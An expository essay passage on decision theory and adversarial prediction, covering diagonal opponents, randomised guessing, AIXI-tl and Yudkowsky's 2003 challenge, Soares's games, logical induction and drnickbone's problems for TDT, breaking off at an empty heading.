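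One participant called forced guessing unfair because the game magnifies minute errors, and the problem disappears if the predictor may say that it doesn't know. Another replied that people often have to act whether they know or not, and that real life can be unfair too. A third objected that someone could construct such a game against any method of prediction. The answer was that such a game is still a good objection to anyone who claims that a method wins every game.

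The disagreement is partly about what is being tested. Logarithmic scoring tests a player's probabilities, whereas forced guessing also tests the rule that turns those probabilities into an action. The ideal predictor's probabilities are nearly as good as any against this opponent. It loses at forced guessing because it always guesses whichever bit seems slightly more likely, and the opponent knows this.

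### Should an agent expect to meet such an opponent?

Yudkowsky thought that an agent whose beliefs are never far wrong should usually make decisions that aren't far wrong either. He allowed for exceptions in "devilish" environments, and asked whether his critics were assuming an adversary that is "strictly more superintelligent than you". The discussion's author found this convincing but incomplete, because showing that devilish environments are rare requires a justified prior probability distribution over all possible environments, including those that no computer could simulate. He knew of no such distribution, and doubted that anyone could construct one.

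For ordinary computable agents, Legg's result makes devilish environments harder to dismiss. The sequence that defeats an agent is at most slightly more complex than the agent, so a prior that favours simplicity can't assign a reasonable probability to the agent's program and a tiny one to the sequence. This doesn't make the agent likely to meet the sequence, which depends on whether somebody has the agent's program, or can predict it well enough, and gains from its mistakes.

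In another online discussion, a commenter dismissed problems of this type. He said that a very powerful being that simulates someone in order to frustrate them will succeed, and that there is nothing more to learn. Someone replied that people make weak and noisy guesses about one another's decisions all the time, so a theory that ignores this is slightly wrong in many ordinary situations, and an extreme case makes the error easier to see. The commenter doubted that a perfect predictor nobody can resist teaches us much about weak predictors that people could take into account if they made the effort. He has a point about the diagonal opponent, which wins every round against any agent that doesn't randomise, so its wins can't show that one such agent reasons better than another.

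### Escaping by tossing a coin

An agent can protect itself by making its guesses random. Let q be the probability that it guesses 1, and suppose the opponent knows q but can't predict the individual guesses. The opponent's best plan is to write down the bit that the agent is less likely to guess. The agent's average result in each round is then

−|2q − 1| dollars

An agent that guesses 1 with probability 0.7 loses 40 cents a round on average, while one that tosses a fair coin breaks even on average, which is the best an agent can do against this opponent. Over ten rounds, a deterministic agent is certain to lose $10, while the coin-tossing agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing that much. Legg notes that a sequence generator can estimate a randomising predictor's probabilities and produce the less likely bit each time, which limits the predictor to guessing correctly in about half the rounds.

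The opponent must also be unable to work out the result of the toss. Hibbard distinguishes truly random choices, which win half the rounds against anyone, from pseudorandom ones, which a program computes from a starting number, so an opponent with enough computing power can compute them too.

It matters just as much that the opponent commits before the coin lands. If it can see the toss before writing down its bit, the agent loses $10 again, and that advantage has nothing to do with computing power. In a comment on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one reader similarly imagined a predictor with a time machine, which would beat random choices too because it could go back and try again whenever it was wrong.

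In the 2011 discussion, one participant proposed using randomness to do more than break even. The agent would keep a weight for every computable strategy, raise the weights of those that do well, and choose its moves at random in proportion to the weights. He claimed that in games with bounded payoffs it would do as well on average as the best computable strategy, to within a constant. The general idea is sound, but the gap can exceed any constant. If the bits come from a fair coin, every player averages zero, but the luckier of "always 0" and "always 1" is ahead by about $2.46 on average after ten rounds and by about $80 after 10,000. The gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, which is still much slower than the losses of an agent that loses $1 every round.

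Randomising also can't solve the problem when the player makes a single irreversible choice. Another participant described a game in which the player chooses +1 or −1 once, the environment then chooses +1 or −1, and the player receives the product of the two numbers in every later round. A player who tosses a coin averages zero, while one who happens to pick the right number earns 1 per round forever.

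### Is it fair to punish randomisers?

An unpredictable coin can also be worth paying for. In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Ahmed considers a version of Death in Damascus in which fleeing is free, and the traveller can pay a small fee to decide by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. Ahmed argues that the traveller should obviously pay, and that CDT is false because it implies otherwise.

Let p be the traveller's probability that Death is in Damascus. Going to Aleppo then gives a chance p of survival, staying in Damascus gives 1 − p, and tossing the coin gives one half. At least one of p and 1 − p is one half or more, so CDT always rates choosing one of the cities outright at least as highly as tossing the coin, and the fee makes the coin strictly worse. If survival is worth $1,000,000, the coin costs $1 and Death always predicts unrandomised choices correctly, people who buy the coin average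 $499,999 and people who choose without it get nothing.

This seems a fair test of CDT. Death treats every traveller alike, anyone may buy the coin, and Death's better predictions no longer guarantee it a win. It is a better test than the original case because a traveller can improve her chances by choosing well. Defenders of CDT may again reject average winnings as a measure, but it is harder for them to say here that the game rewards irrationality. People who use the coin do better because Death can't find them as easily, not because it rewards them for using one.

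Nozick's predictor deters agents from tossing a coin to evade prediction by leaving the box empty for those who do. Whether this penalty is fair depends on what triggers it. An agent's policy here includes the probabilities with which it acts. If Omega fines everyone whose policy gives each option a 50% chance, it treats all agents with that policy alike. If it fines those who toss a coin but spares those who reach the same probabilities through random noise in the brain, it penalises the method of choosing rather than the policy.

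A penalty on randomising can still leave the agent a sensible choice. Suppose that in the guessing game the opponent charges 40 cents for each coin toss. Over ten rounds, an agent that randomises loses $4 on average, much less than the $10 it would lose without tossing. If each toss costs $2, randomising loses $20 on average, so the agent should stop tossing and accept the $10 loss. Agents that make this comparison correctly do better than those that always randomise or never do, so the game can still test how well they choose. If the charge is so high that no agent can avoid a heavy loss, failing to win shows only that the opponent has made winning impossible.

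### Can each party outcompute the other?

So far only the opponent has known what the other party would do. The philosopher Michael Scriven gave the agent that advantage in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He imagined a chooser who wants above all to prove a predictor wrong. She knows what information the predictor has and has time to draw every relevant conclusion from it. If the information implied that she would choose a particular option, she would work this out and choose another. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none at all.

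Copying the prediction and then defying it beats choosing at random, if it works. With n options, the predictor still guesses a random choice correctly 1/n of the time. If surprising the predictor is worth u to the chooser, the copying strategy is therefore worth u/n more on average. With two options and $100 for a surprise, the chooser earns an average of $50 by flipping a coin and $100 by copying. Scriven concluded that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, however much the predictor knows and however well it calculates.

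David Lewis, who later defended CDT, and Richardson answered Scriven in their 1966 paper *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They said his argument needs two assumptions. The predictor must be able to do enough computing to finish its prediction, or its failure shows only that it was too weak. The chooser must be able to do enough to copy that prediction, or she won't know what to defy. But each has to follow the other's calculation, so the amount of computing each needs depends on how much the other does.

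Suppose that following another party's reasoning takes one more step than that party took. If the chooser takes 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,001 to predict her. The chooser then needs 1,002 to reproduce that prediction, and the predictor needs 1,003. No pair of budgets lets both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction succeeds, because the chooser never learns which prediction to defy. If only the chooser finishes, the predictor has to guess.

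Lewis and Richardson thought that ordinary language hides the difficulty. For any particular chooser there could be a predictor with enough computing power, and for any particular predictor there could be a chooser with enough. It doesn't follow that both could have enough against each other, though saying "both can in principle do enough" can suggest that it does. Similarly, each of two people can always name a larger number than the other has named, but they can't both have named the larger number.

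Lewis and Richardson also considered a chooser with no limit on how much she can calculate, who postpones her choice until she has either replicated the prediction or found out that the predictor can't finish. No finite predictor could beat her. But if a chooser may be unlimited, so may a predictor, and then neither stops until it has finished. If one ever finished, the other could finish too, and both would have calculated enough. If neither can finish, both calculate forever, which they denied is possible even in principle.

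Their argument also limits the diagonal opponent. For every agent that doesn't randomise, there can be an opponent strong enough to beat it, but it doesn't follow that one opponent can beat every agent. Similarly, Hibbard's results show that one evader can beat all the predictors within a given time limit, but a predictor with a large enough advantage over that evader can beat it.

Computing power matters much less if the predictor has to reveal its prediction. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, describes a superintelligence that must predict whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon. It records its prediction by pressing a red or a blue button at 11:59. A simple circuit detects which button it pressed and lights the bulb of the other color. The predictor will be wrong even if it understands the circuit completely, however fast it computes. The circuit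 doesn't need to simulate the predictor, so the objection about computing budgets doesn't apply. Likewise, an agent in the guessing game could win all ten rounds with hardly any computing if the opponent had to show its bit first.

In a short 1971 paper, *Free Will and Speed of Computation*, the statistician I. J. Good claimed that people have free will in a strong sense only if they "can think or compute fast enough" to outperform those who might predict them. On that view, a person's freedom would depend partly on who else is around. She could have it when her only potential predictors were slow and lose it when a faster one arrived, though nothing about her had changed. This is an odd consequence for a theory of free will, but it describes the guessing game well, because the same program can be safe against one opponent and lose every round against another.

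### Rock-paper-scissors with equal budgets

In 2009, participants in an online discussion of timeless decision theory considered what happens when neither side is faster, starting with rock-paper-scissors between two programs. One participant proposed simulating the opponent and playing whatever beat its move. Another replied that he would choose his move by a calculation on an astronomical number of digits of π, which by assumption he could complete and his opponent couldn't. The first conceded that the side with more computing power might win if neither had a private source of randomness.

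He proposed a tournament in which every program can read its opponent's source code and gets the same 100 million ticks of computing time. The programming language has no random function, and a program that stops without choosing a move loses two points.

The proposed solution was for the program to spend almost its whole time budget on a calculation that nobody can shorten. The program starts with a number and applies SHA-512, a standard function that scrambles its input into a 512-bit number. It keeps applying the function to each new result until its time has almost run out. It then divides the last number by three and uses the remainder, 0, 1 or 2, to choose rock, paper or scissors.

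Even an opponent that can read every line of this program can't work out its move in time, because it would have to carry out the whole chain of calculations and then pick the winning reply. It can do no better than treat the three moves as equally likely. If the opponent uses the same method, neither program can gain by changing. The programmer picks the starting number at random, which would stop a rival programmer from working out the move in advance and storing it in another program.

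The program has in effect made its own private coin, even though every step is deterministic. The coin is private only because the opponent has no time to compute it, and the time margin is small. If the program stops too early, or if the opponent has a slightly faster version of SHA-512, the opponent can complete the chain in time to reply. A mathematical shortcut for long chains would have the same effect, though the solution's author thought such a shortcut very unlikely for any chain of a practical length. Another participant added that a fast way to compute long chains would also make it easier to find two inputs with the same output, which designers of such functions try to prevent.

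No opponent can exploit a program that plays this way, but it doesn't exploit other programs either. Against a program that always plays rock, it still wins only a third of the time. The participant who proposed the tournament suggested dividing the prize money among only the top fifth of the players, so that programmers would have to look for weaknesses in the other programs.

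## How much computing power may a fair opponent have?

Every program in the rock-paper-scissors tournament had the same time budget as its opponents. Fairness is harder to judge when the contestants have equal budgets but play different opponents. This problem came up in 2003 on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AGI), under the title "Breaking AIXI-tl". Yudkowsky said he had a challenge on which AIXI-tl, an agent claimed on mathematical grounds to be the best of its size, would do worse than a human mind held to the same limits.

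### AIXI and AIXI-tl

The computer scientist Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an idealised agent called AIXI, which starts out knowing almost nothing about its environment. In each round the agent produces an action, and the environment reads the action and replies with an observation and a reward. AIXI assumes only that some computer program generates these replies, possibly with an element of chance. As in Solomonoff induction, it considers every program that fits the history so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. It then follows the policy p with the highest value of

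Σ 2^(−length of q) × V(p, q)

The sum runs over the environment programs q, whose lengths are measured in bits, and V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect from q. Suppose only two programs fit the history and one round is left. In a 3-bit program, the left button pays $1 and the right button pays nothing. In a 5-bit program, the right button pays $5 and the left button pays nothing. The left button then scores 1/8 × 1 = 0.125 and the right button scores 1/32 × 5 ≈ 0.156, so AIXI presses the right button.

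No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter also defined AIXI-tl, which chooses among programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of expected reward. AIXI-tl considers only programs that provably never estimate more reward than AIXI's own calculation would support, and it follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter claims that AIXI-tl is "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent within the same limits on time and length.

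This method requires a very long search. It runs about 2^l programs for up to t steps each, so one decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. A contributor to *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a collection of messages about Hutter's work, loosely described the method as evaluating all the programs of a given length and running the best one. The contributor doubted that anyone would build a useful machine this way.

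### The challenge of 2003

Yudkowsky promised the list a challenge that was "intuitively fair", physically realizable, and similar to important real-life problems. Performance would be judged only by the rewards received, so nobody could say that AIXI-tl had been pursuing some other goal.

Legg, who was also on the list, guessed that the challenge involved Gödel's theorem. Kurt Gödel showed how to take any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic and construct a true statement that the system can't prove. Legg suggested showing AIXI-tl a series of mathematical statements, some of Gödel's kind, and rewarding it for correctly identifying which were true.

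Yudkowsky had a different challenge in mind, and he thought AIXI-tl would win Legg's contest easily. People can't prove outright that a Gödel statement is true either. They believe it because they believe the system is consistent, and they think so because nobody has yet found a contradiction. AIXI-tl could learn from experience in the same way. If the judge penalised it for a wrong answer, it would look for a better account of how the judge marked the answers. Yudkowsky said it would learn the judge's method perfectly if a program within the limits t and l could imitate the judge, a condition that turned out to matter for his own challenge. Otherwise, he expected it to do at least as well as a human mind within those limits.

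His challenge was a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With illustrative payoffs in dollars, a player receives:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $2 | $0 |
| Defect | $3 | $1 |

Defecting pays $1 more whatever the copy does. But an exact copy in the same situation will make the same choice, so either both cooperate and get $2 each, or both defect and get $1 each. A human mind that knows it is playing its own copy can work this out and cooperate. AIXI-tl cannot identify itself with a program in its environment. On Yudkowsky's account, it misses the symmetry and defects, and so does its copy, so it gets $1 while the human mind gets $2.

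Wei Dai, who later proposed updateless decision theory, questioned the reasoning that Yudkowsky attributed to the human player, which was that rational players in a symmetrical game should cooperate because they will all decide alike. This idea comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who called it superrationality, and Dai said that, as far as he knew, game theorists didn't generally accept it. Yudkowsky answered with what he called the Golden Law, under which an agent should evaluate an action as though it were choosing for every decision process similar enough to its own, wherever that process runs. He noted that this also gives a clear answer to Newcomb's problem. The Golden Law is recognisably an early version of the logical decision theories.

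Dai's question is a serious one for the challenge. If two players get rich by cooperating with their copies, a defender of CDT can say that the game rewards irrationality, as Gibbard and Harper said about one-boxers. In a later online discussion, another critic complained that Yudkowsky judged minds by a few hand-picked games, since any feature of a decision theory that helps in one game is useless or harmful in others. Someone replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma was hardly cherry-picked, because it is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation.

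### A copy that takes a million steps

Another objection concerns computing power and doesn't depend on any view of superrationality. With l = 10 and t = 1,000, there are 1,024 programs of exactly 10 bits, and AIXI-tl takes about a million steps to make one decision. Its copy does the same. None of the programs that AIXI-tl runs can carry out the copy's calculation, because each has to finish within 1,000 steps.

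| | Steps the contestant takes | Steps its copy takes | Steps allowed to any one program the contestant may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mind within the limits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AIXI-tl | 1,024,000 | 1,024,000 | 1,000 |

Ten bits are too few to hold a human mind, but small numbers make the ratio easy to see. The ratio depends only on l and doubles with each extra bit. With l = 20, the copy takes about a billion steps, while each program still has 1,000.

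So the condition that Yudkowsky attached to Legg's contest fails here. No program within the limits can imitate the copy step by step, although one might still guess its move by a shorter method. The human mind's copy is a program within the limits, so the same t and l give the two contestants very different opponents.

It is less clear that the difference puts AIXI-tl at a disadvantage. AIXI-tl has a thousand times more computing time than the human mind, and its opponent is stronger than the human's only because it has the same extra time. Each contestant takes as many steps as the opponent it faces. If a fair match is one between equals, both games are fair. The mismatch appears only in the last column of the table, and it comes from the way AIXI-tl divides its time.

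The difference between the opponents matters more for Hutter's claim. He compares agents by how well they do over the same range of environments, but the challenge puts them in different ones. If both contestants instead played an opponent certain to cooperate, AIXI-tl would defect and get $3, while a human mind that cooperated would get $2. Against an opponent certain to defect, AIXI-tl would get $1 and the cooperator nothing. AIXI-tl is $1 ahead in both cases, but $1 behind when each contestant plays its own copy.

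A cooperator meets a cooperative copy more often than a defector does, just as a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem finds a full box more often than a two-boxer does. The challenge doesn't refute Hutter's claim, but it raises the question of whether he was measuring the right thing.

AIXI-tl was also less realizable than Yudkowsky suggested. With programs limited to 400 bits (l = 400), it would need more than 10¹²⁰ steps for a single decision, even if each program ran for only one step. That exceeds the estimate Hibbard cites for all the operations the universe has ever performed, and a description of a human mind would take far more than 400 bits. A contributor to the *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* gave a more hopeful personal estimate that the exponent in the computing time of Hutter's approach could be small enough in practice for human-level intelligence on silicon chips.

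### Would a weaker copy change the result?

There are good reasons to think AIXI-tl would still lose even if it could follow its copy's reasoning, which suggests that the copy's million steps are not why it loses.

The human mind cooperates because it knows that the other player is a copy, and knowing this takes very little computing. It doesn't win by simulating the copy. With 1,000 steps, it couldn't run a 1,000-step copy and still have time to decide, as Lewis and Richardson's argument about predictors and choosers shows.

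Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later designed a version of AIXI for which the gap doesn't exist. The agent and the programs in its environment can all consult the same idealised oracle, which answers questions about what any of these programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Where every definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random. A copy of the agent is now one of the environments the agent considers. But suppose that two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each treats the other's move as independent of its own. If p is the probability that the other will cooperate, then

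- cooperating is worth 2p
- defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p

Defecting earns $1 more than cooperating for every value of p, so both agents defect and get $1 each. The loss still occurs even though neither agent has more computing power than the other.

Repeated play supports the same conclusion. An agent that weighs hypotheses as AIXI does, but looks only one round ahead, can consider the hypothesis that the other player always makes the same move as the agent. A very short program can express this hypothesis, because the environment receives the agent's action before it replies. The program runs in a few steps, however long the other player takes to compute its move. If the hypothesis is true, cooperating earns the agent $1 more than defecting. On any hypothesis in which the other player's move doesn't depend on the agent's, cooperating earns $1 less. The agent should therefore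 cooperate once it gives the matching hypothesis a weight of more than one half.

Whether AIXI-tl ever reaches that point depends on how play begins. If both copies defect in every round, the evidence fits "it matches me" and "it always defects" equally well, so the ratio between the two hypotheses' weights never changes. After a few rounds in which both happened to cooperate, the matching hypothesis would fit the evidence much better than its simplest rivals. AIXI-tl can therefore learn about its copy even though the copy is too big for it to simulate. It keeps defecting because of the weights it started with and because it never tries cooperating.

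The objection about computing power is therefore right as a defence of Hutter's claim, but mostly wrong as an explanation of the lost dollar. An agent defects, however fast it runs, if it treats its copy's move as independent of its own.

### Soares's games

In 2014 Nate Soares described two more games that AIXI-tl loses when built as a physical machine, neither of which requires an opponent with much computing power.

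In one game, an agent offers a trade, but only to a partner that has rewritten its own program to guarantee that it will carry out its side. No output AIXI-tl can send changes its program, so it never gets the trade. In the other game, two agents could profit by cooperating, but one of them could also exploit its partner by doing a lot of computing. The partner can measure the heat from the other agent's computer, and it cooperates only if that computer stays cool. AIXI-tl runs through its whole list of programs before every decision, so it gets hot even when it would have cooperated.

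Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines that exchange messages, each with a private work tape that the other can't read. Both games break the assumption that the work tapes are private. A thermometer gives the partner some information about what is on AIXI-tl's work tape, and the trade requires someone to write on it.

The other agent in the trading game refuses anyone who hasn't made the change, so the game doesn't single out AIXI-tl. Soares gave an example of a simple program that makes the change and wins. But the game is fair only if rewriting oneself counts as an available action. If it does, AIXI-tl loses because it can't perform an action that others can, much as a person who can't swim loses a swimming race. If it doesn't, two agents who would both honour the trade get different results because of how they are built, which Yudkowsky's definition of a decision-determined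 problem rules out. This difficulty is sharper in the heat game, where two agents may both intend to cooperate and the one that thinks harder about it gets less.

Soares considered connecting AIXI-tl's output to its own program. He objected that the result would no longer be AIXI-tl, and that nobody could be sure its successor would even have a model of its environment. One reader thought that such an agent would probably replace itself with something useless, but that any agent starting without detailed knowledge of its environment would have the same problem. The reader thought Soares's winning program did better only because its designer knew the rules of the game.

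Another reader proposed a safer arrangement. AIXI-tl would run inside a larger system that saved a backup, replaced its program with one written by AIXI-tl, let the new program run until it finished, and then restored the backup. The system would accept only programs that were certain to finish and couldn't touch the backup. A machine running AIXI-tl could then change its own program for long enough to complete a trade. The reader admitted that an especially hostile Omega might insist on an empty backup. Soares thought some such variant might be made useful, but called this a backwards way to study self-modifying agents.

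The reader's remark about inside knowledge is a fair criticism of the comparison. Soares's program wins because he wrote it for this game, so we learn little from its success about how a general agent ought to reason. But the game does show, as Soares intended, that even someone who could build AIXI-tl wouldn't have an ideal agent. It also shows that limiting an opponent's computing power wouldn't be enough to make a test fair, because a slow opponent with a thermometer can defeat an agent that thinks a million times faster.

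### The hash game

The post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a very easy game. The player sees a random-looking string h of 512 bits and presses a button marked 0 or 1. Pressing 1 pays $1 and pressing 0 pays nothing. Either way, the game then reveals a 256-bit string s that SHA-512, the scrambling function from the rock-paper-scissors tournament, turns into h. Then a new round begins. The strings don't affect the payoff, so the player should press 1 every time.

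According to the post, AIXI would usually do so. It would notice that every h so far was a valid hash, meaning the SHA-512 output of some 256-bit string. With unlimited computing power, it could confirm that the new h was also valid and carry on as before.

AIXI-tl can't confirm this before it has to press a button, because it hasn't seen the new s, and searching for it could mean trying all 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) strings. It therefore can't prove that its best explanation of the past rounds also covers the present one. It could fall back on a model in which the earlier strings were hashes and this one is random. But that model treats the current round as different from the earlier ones, so past rewards don't show what the buttons do now. In such a model, it might be that pressing 0 earns a reward this round and pressing 1 doesn't. If the programming language makes that model short, AIXI-tl may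 press 0. It will be in the same position in every later round.

A commenter objected that AIXI-tl should cope, because the link between h and s has nothing to do with the link between the buttons and the money. The commenter added that an agent that failed here would also fail if both strings were noise. The post's author replied that the validity of h could well be relevant, because a player that learned today's string was not a valid hash would know it was no longer playing the same game.

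The lengths of the strings suggest a further answer. A program that describes a past round as a hash and its source has to store only the 256 bits of s, because h follows from them, while a program that describes the round as noise has to store all 768 bits. After ten rounds the noise description is 5,120 bits longer, and an agent that favours short programs gives it almost no weight. So AIXI-tl can't treat every string as noise, which is how it would have learned to press 1 in the commenter's version. The explanations left to it fit the past rounds, but it can't extend them to the present one.

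This makes the failure plausible but doesn't prove it. The post says only that AIXI-tl may consistently prefer 0. Whether it does depends on the programming language and on what AIXI-tl can prove about the game.

If AIXI-tl does fail this test, the test is the fairest its critics have devised. Everyone who presses 1 gets $1, however they decided. The opponent needs almost no computing power, since it picks s first and applies SHA-512 once. The winning policy is about as short and quick as a program can be, well within the limits t and l. AIXI-tl may still not choose it, because it follows the program with the highest lower bound on reward that it can prove, and nobody can prove a high bound for a round that might be special. AIXI-tl's guarantee is about these provable bounds, which in this test differ from the money a program would earn.

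The choice of programming language also causes problems outside this game. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that a bad choice can give AIXI nearly the lowest possible score on a standard measure of machine intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments. With a suitable choice, any computable policy can get nearly the highest possible score.

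A weaker standard is Pareto optimality, which requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The same work shows that every policy meets this standard when the environments include all the computable ones, because if two policies ever act differently, some computable environment gives a large reward for one of the two actions and nothing for the other. The Omega who rewards foolish theories is one such environment, and a useful standard has to exclude some of them.

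### Success against limited rivals

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can achieve from experience, suggests setting a limit on computing power and requiring the agent to succeed only against opponents that stay within it. Hibbard's predictor, which eventually beats every evader that runs within a given time limit, meets a standard of this kind.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning about mathematics and called the result logical induction. Their reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including unsettled ones, and revises these probabilities daily. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and traders can buy and sell these shares. Each trader is an efficiently computable program, which here means that its running time on day n must be polynomial in n, such as n² or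 n³ steps.

A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible profit grows without limit while its possible loss never exceeds some fixed amount. A profit or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of truth values that the proofs so far have not ruled out. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit the reasoner.

Suppose the reasoner keeps offering claims that some distant digit of π is a 7 at a price of 8 cents, even though 10% of such claims are true. A trader starts with $1, stakes about 2% of its money each time, and waits for each bet to settle before making the next. Its money typically grows by about 0.25% per bet, reaching roughly $12.60 after 1,000 bets, and can keep growing without limit. The trader can never lose more than its original dollar. A reasoner that satisfies the criterion therefore can't keep offering that price.

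Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. It runs more traders over time, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which the traders together would make almost no profit. The reasoner has to do the traders' calculations as well as its own, so it needs more time than any one of them.

A reasoner of this kind would avoid AIXI-tl's trouble in the hash game. Suppose it sets a price each day on the claim that today's string is a valid hash. If the price stayed at 90 cents, a trader that bought one share a day would make 10 cents a day, because the strings are always valid. The price must therefore rise towards $1, although the reasoner can't prove the claim on the day it matters. It learns the pattern from a long run of cases, as a person would.

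### Testing promises

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed a standard for choices, called bounded inductive rationality, that is similar to the one logical induction sets for beliefs. Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems, with rewards between 0 and 1. In each round it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get.

The agent also has rivals, which the theory calls hypotheses. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward for taking it. The agent has to meet two requirements:

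1. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on ignoring the hypothesis only if, over these tests, the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An agent can't satisfy both requirements by being pessimistic. If its estimates are low, honest hypotheses will outbid them and pass their tests. If it raises its estimates to match, it has to earn rewards that justify them.

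Suppose that in every round an agent can take either 40 cents or a sealed box. A predictor that can compute the agent's choice has put $1 in the box if the agent will take the 40 cents, and nothing if it will take the box. The agent can't get the more valuable option, because whichever one it takes, the other is worth more. Under bounded inductive rationality, a hypothesis that recommends the box and promises 90 cents yields nothing whenever the agent tests it, while one that recommends the 40 cents and promises 40 cents always yields what it promises. The agent therefore ends up taking the 40 cents in nearly every round. It isn't at fault for missing the dollar, because the box would have been empty if it had chosen the box.

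The standard also gives a sensible result in a repeated version of the 2003 challenge. Suppose an agent of this kind plays an exact copy of itself, with the same history and no private source of randomness, and the payoffs are divided by three to keep them between 0 and 1. One hypothesis recommends defecting and promises $3, but whenever the agent tests it, the copy does too, and both get $1. Another recommends cooperating and promises $2, and both get $2 when they test it. The agent can't reject the second hypothesis, so it must average at least $2 in the long run, and the only way to do that against an exact copy is to cooperate in nearly all rounds. This holds however many steps the copy takes, and the agent doesn't need to simulate the copy or know that it is playing one.

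### What a stronger opponent can still do

Both standards limit the computing power of rivals whose advice or bets could expose the agent's failings, but not that of Omega, the opponent that sets the problem. However much computing power Omega has, the agent may lose badly to it and still meet either standard.

The guessing game against a diagonal opponent shows this. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A player who always said 1 might have won most of the rounds on the bits the opponent actually wrote, but whenever the agent tests this policy by saying 1, the opponent has written 0. Every hypothesis that predicts a win therefore fails its tests, and the agent's estimates fall towards zero. The agent keeps losing without violating any of the theory's requirements.

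If the agent has a coin that the opponent can't predict, tossing it earns 0.5 on average, so a hypothesis that recommends tossing it and promises 0.49 will prove reliable. An agent that meets the standard must then average at least 0.49. Under this standard, a loss counts against the agent only if an efficient hypothesis could have avoided it. This seems a better way to judge a defeat by a stronger opponent than comparing the agent's score with that of a player the opponent wasn't trying to beat.

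In logical induction, a trader with too much computing power can profit from a reasoner that still satisfies the criterion. Suppose that on each day n the reasoner has to price the claim that a certain calculation ends in a 1, and that the calculation takes 2ⁿ steps with no shortcut. On day 30 it takes about a billion steps, while a trader allowed n³ steps has 27,000. If the answers look random to every efficient trader, the price may stay near 50 cents. A trader that can carry out the calculation knows the answer in advance. At that price, it can turn $1 into about $1,000 in ten bets by staking everything each time and waiting for each bet to pay off before placing the next.

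Besides a trader's computing speed, the criterion restricts how its orders can depend on the price. Take a sentence which states that its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought at every price below 50 cents, where the sentence is true, and sold at every other price, where it is false, would make at least 50 cents a day whatever the reasoner did. This trader would need very little computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such traders by requiring every order to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must then do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price. The same kind of sudden switch defeats the ideal predictor in forced guessing.

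The guarantees also apply only in the long run. Neither standard sets a deadline for the agent to learn, so neither covers an agent that meets Omega only once, as in the one-round form of the 2003 challenge. They also don't cover games in which a test does permanent damage, because an agent that has to try every promising hypothesis repeatedly will eventually try one that recommends an irreversible mistake.

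The budget is also a crude limit. A trader that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n counts as efficient, although it already needs about 10³⁰ steps on day 2, while one that takes 1.01ⁿ steps doesn't, although it needs fewer than three on day 100. The distinction is useful for proving theorems about an endless series of days, but in any finite contest it can admit an opponent that no machine could run and exclude one that needs very little computation. A finite contest needs a limit on the number of steps, like the tournament's 100 million ticks.

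## Is it fair to simulate one particular decision theory?

Omega could still seem unfair if everyone's computing steps were capped, because under almost any cap it can run the reasoning of one decision theory and use the result to set every player's payoffs. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, posted on the online forum LessWrong by the user drnickbone in 2012, describes two problems of this kind. TDT agents earn less than CDT agents on both, although Omega never checks which theory a player follows.

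### Problem 1: filling the boxes by someone else's choice

Omega offers the usual two boxes, with $1,000 in the transparent one. Before the player came in, Omega simulated a TDT agent facing this problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if it took both. Omega explains all this to the player but doesn't reveal what the simulated agent chose.

A TDT agent reasons as it would in Newcomb's problem. The simulated agent runs the same algorithm on the same problem, so the two will make the same choice. The TDT agent therefore takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

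The simulated TDT agent took one box, so the opaque box is full, and a CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. An EDT agent can get the same amount by following the TDT agent's reasoning, concluding that the opaque box is full, and taking both. drnickbone adds that the transparent box could hold anything up to $1,000,000. If it held $999,000, the TDT agent would still get $1,000,000, while the other two would get $1,999,000.

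For contrast, drnickbone gives a case of plain discrimination, in which Omega leaves the opaque box empty for anyone running TDT and fills it for everyone else.

| | TDT agent takes one box | TDT agent takes both | CDT agent takes one box | CDT agent takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Discrimination | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
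| Problem 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

If a problem discriminates against TDT agents, nothing a TDT agent does can earn it the million. In Problem 1, the TDT agent gets the million, as it would in Newcomb's problem, and does worse than the CDT agent only because the CDT agent now gets the million too.

### Problem 2: the box a TDT agent is least likely to take

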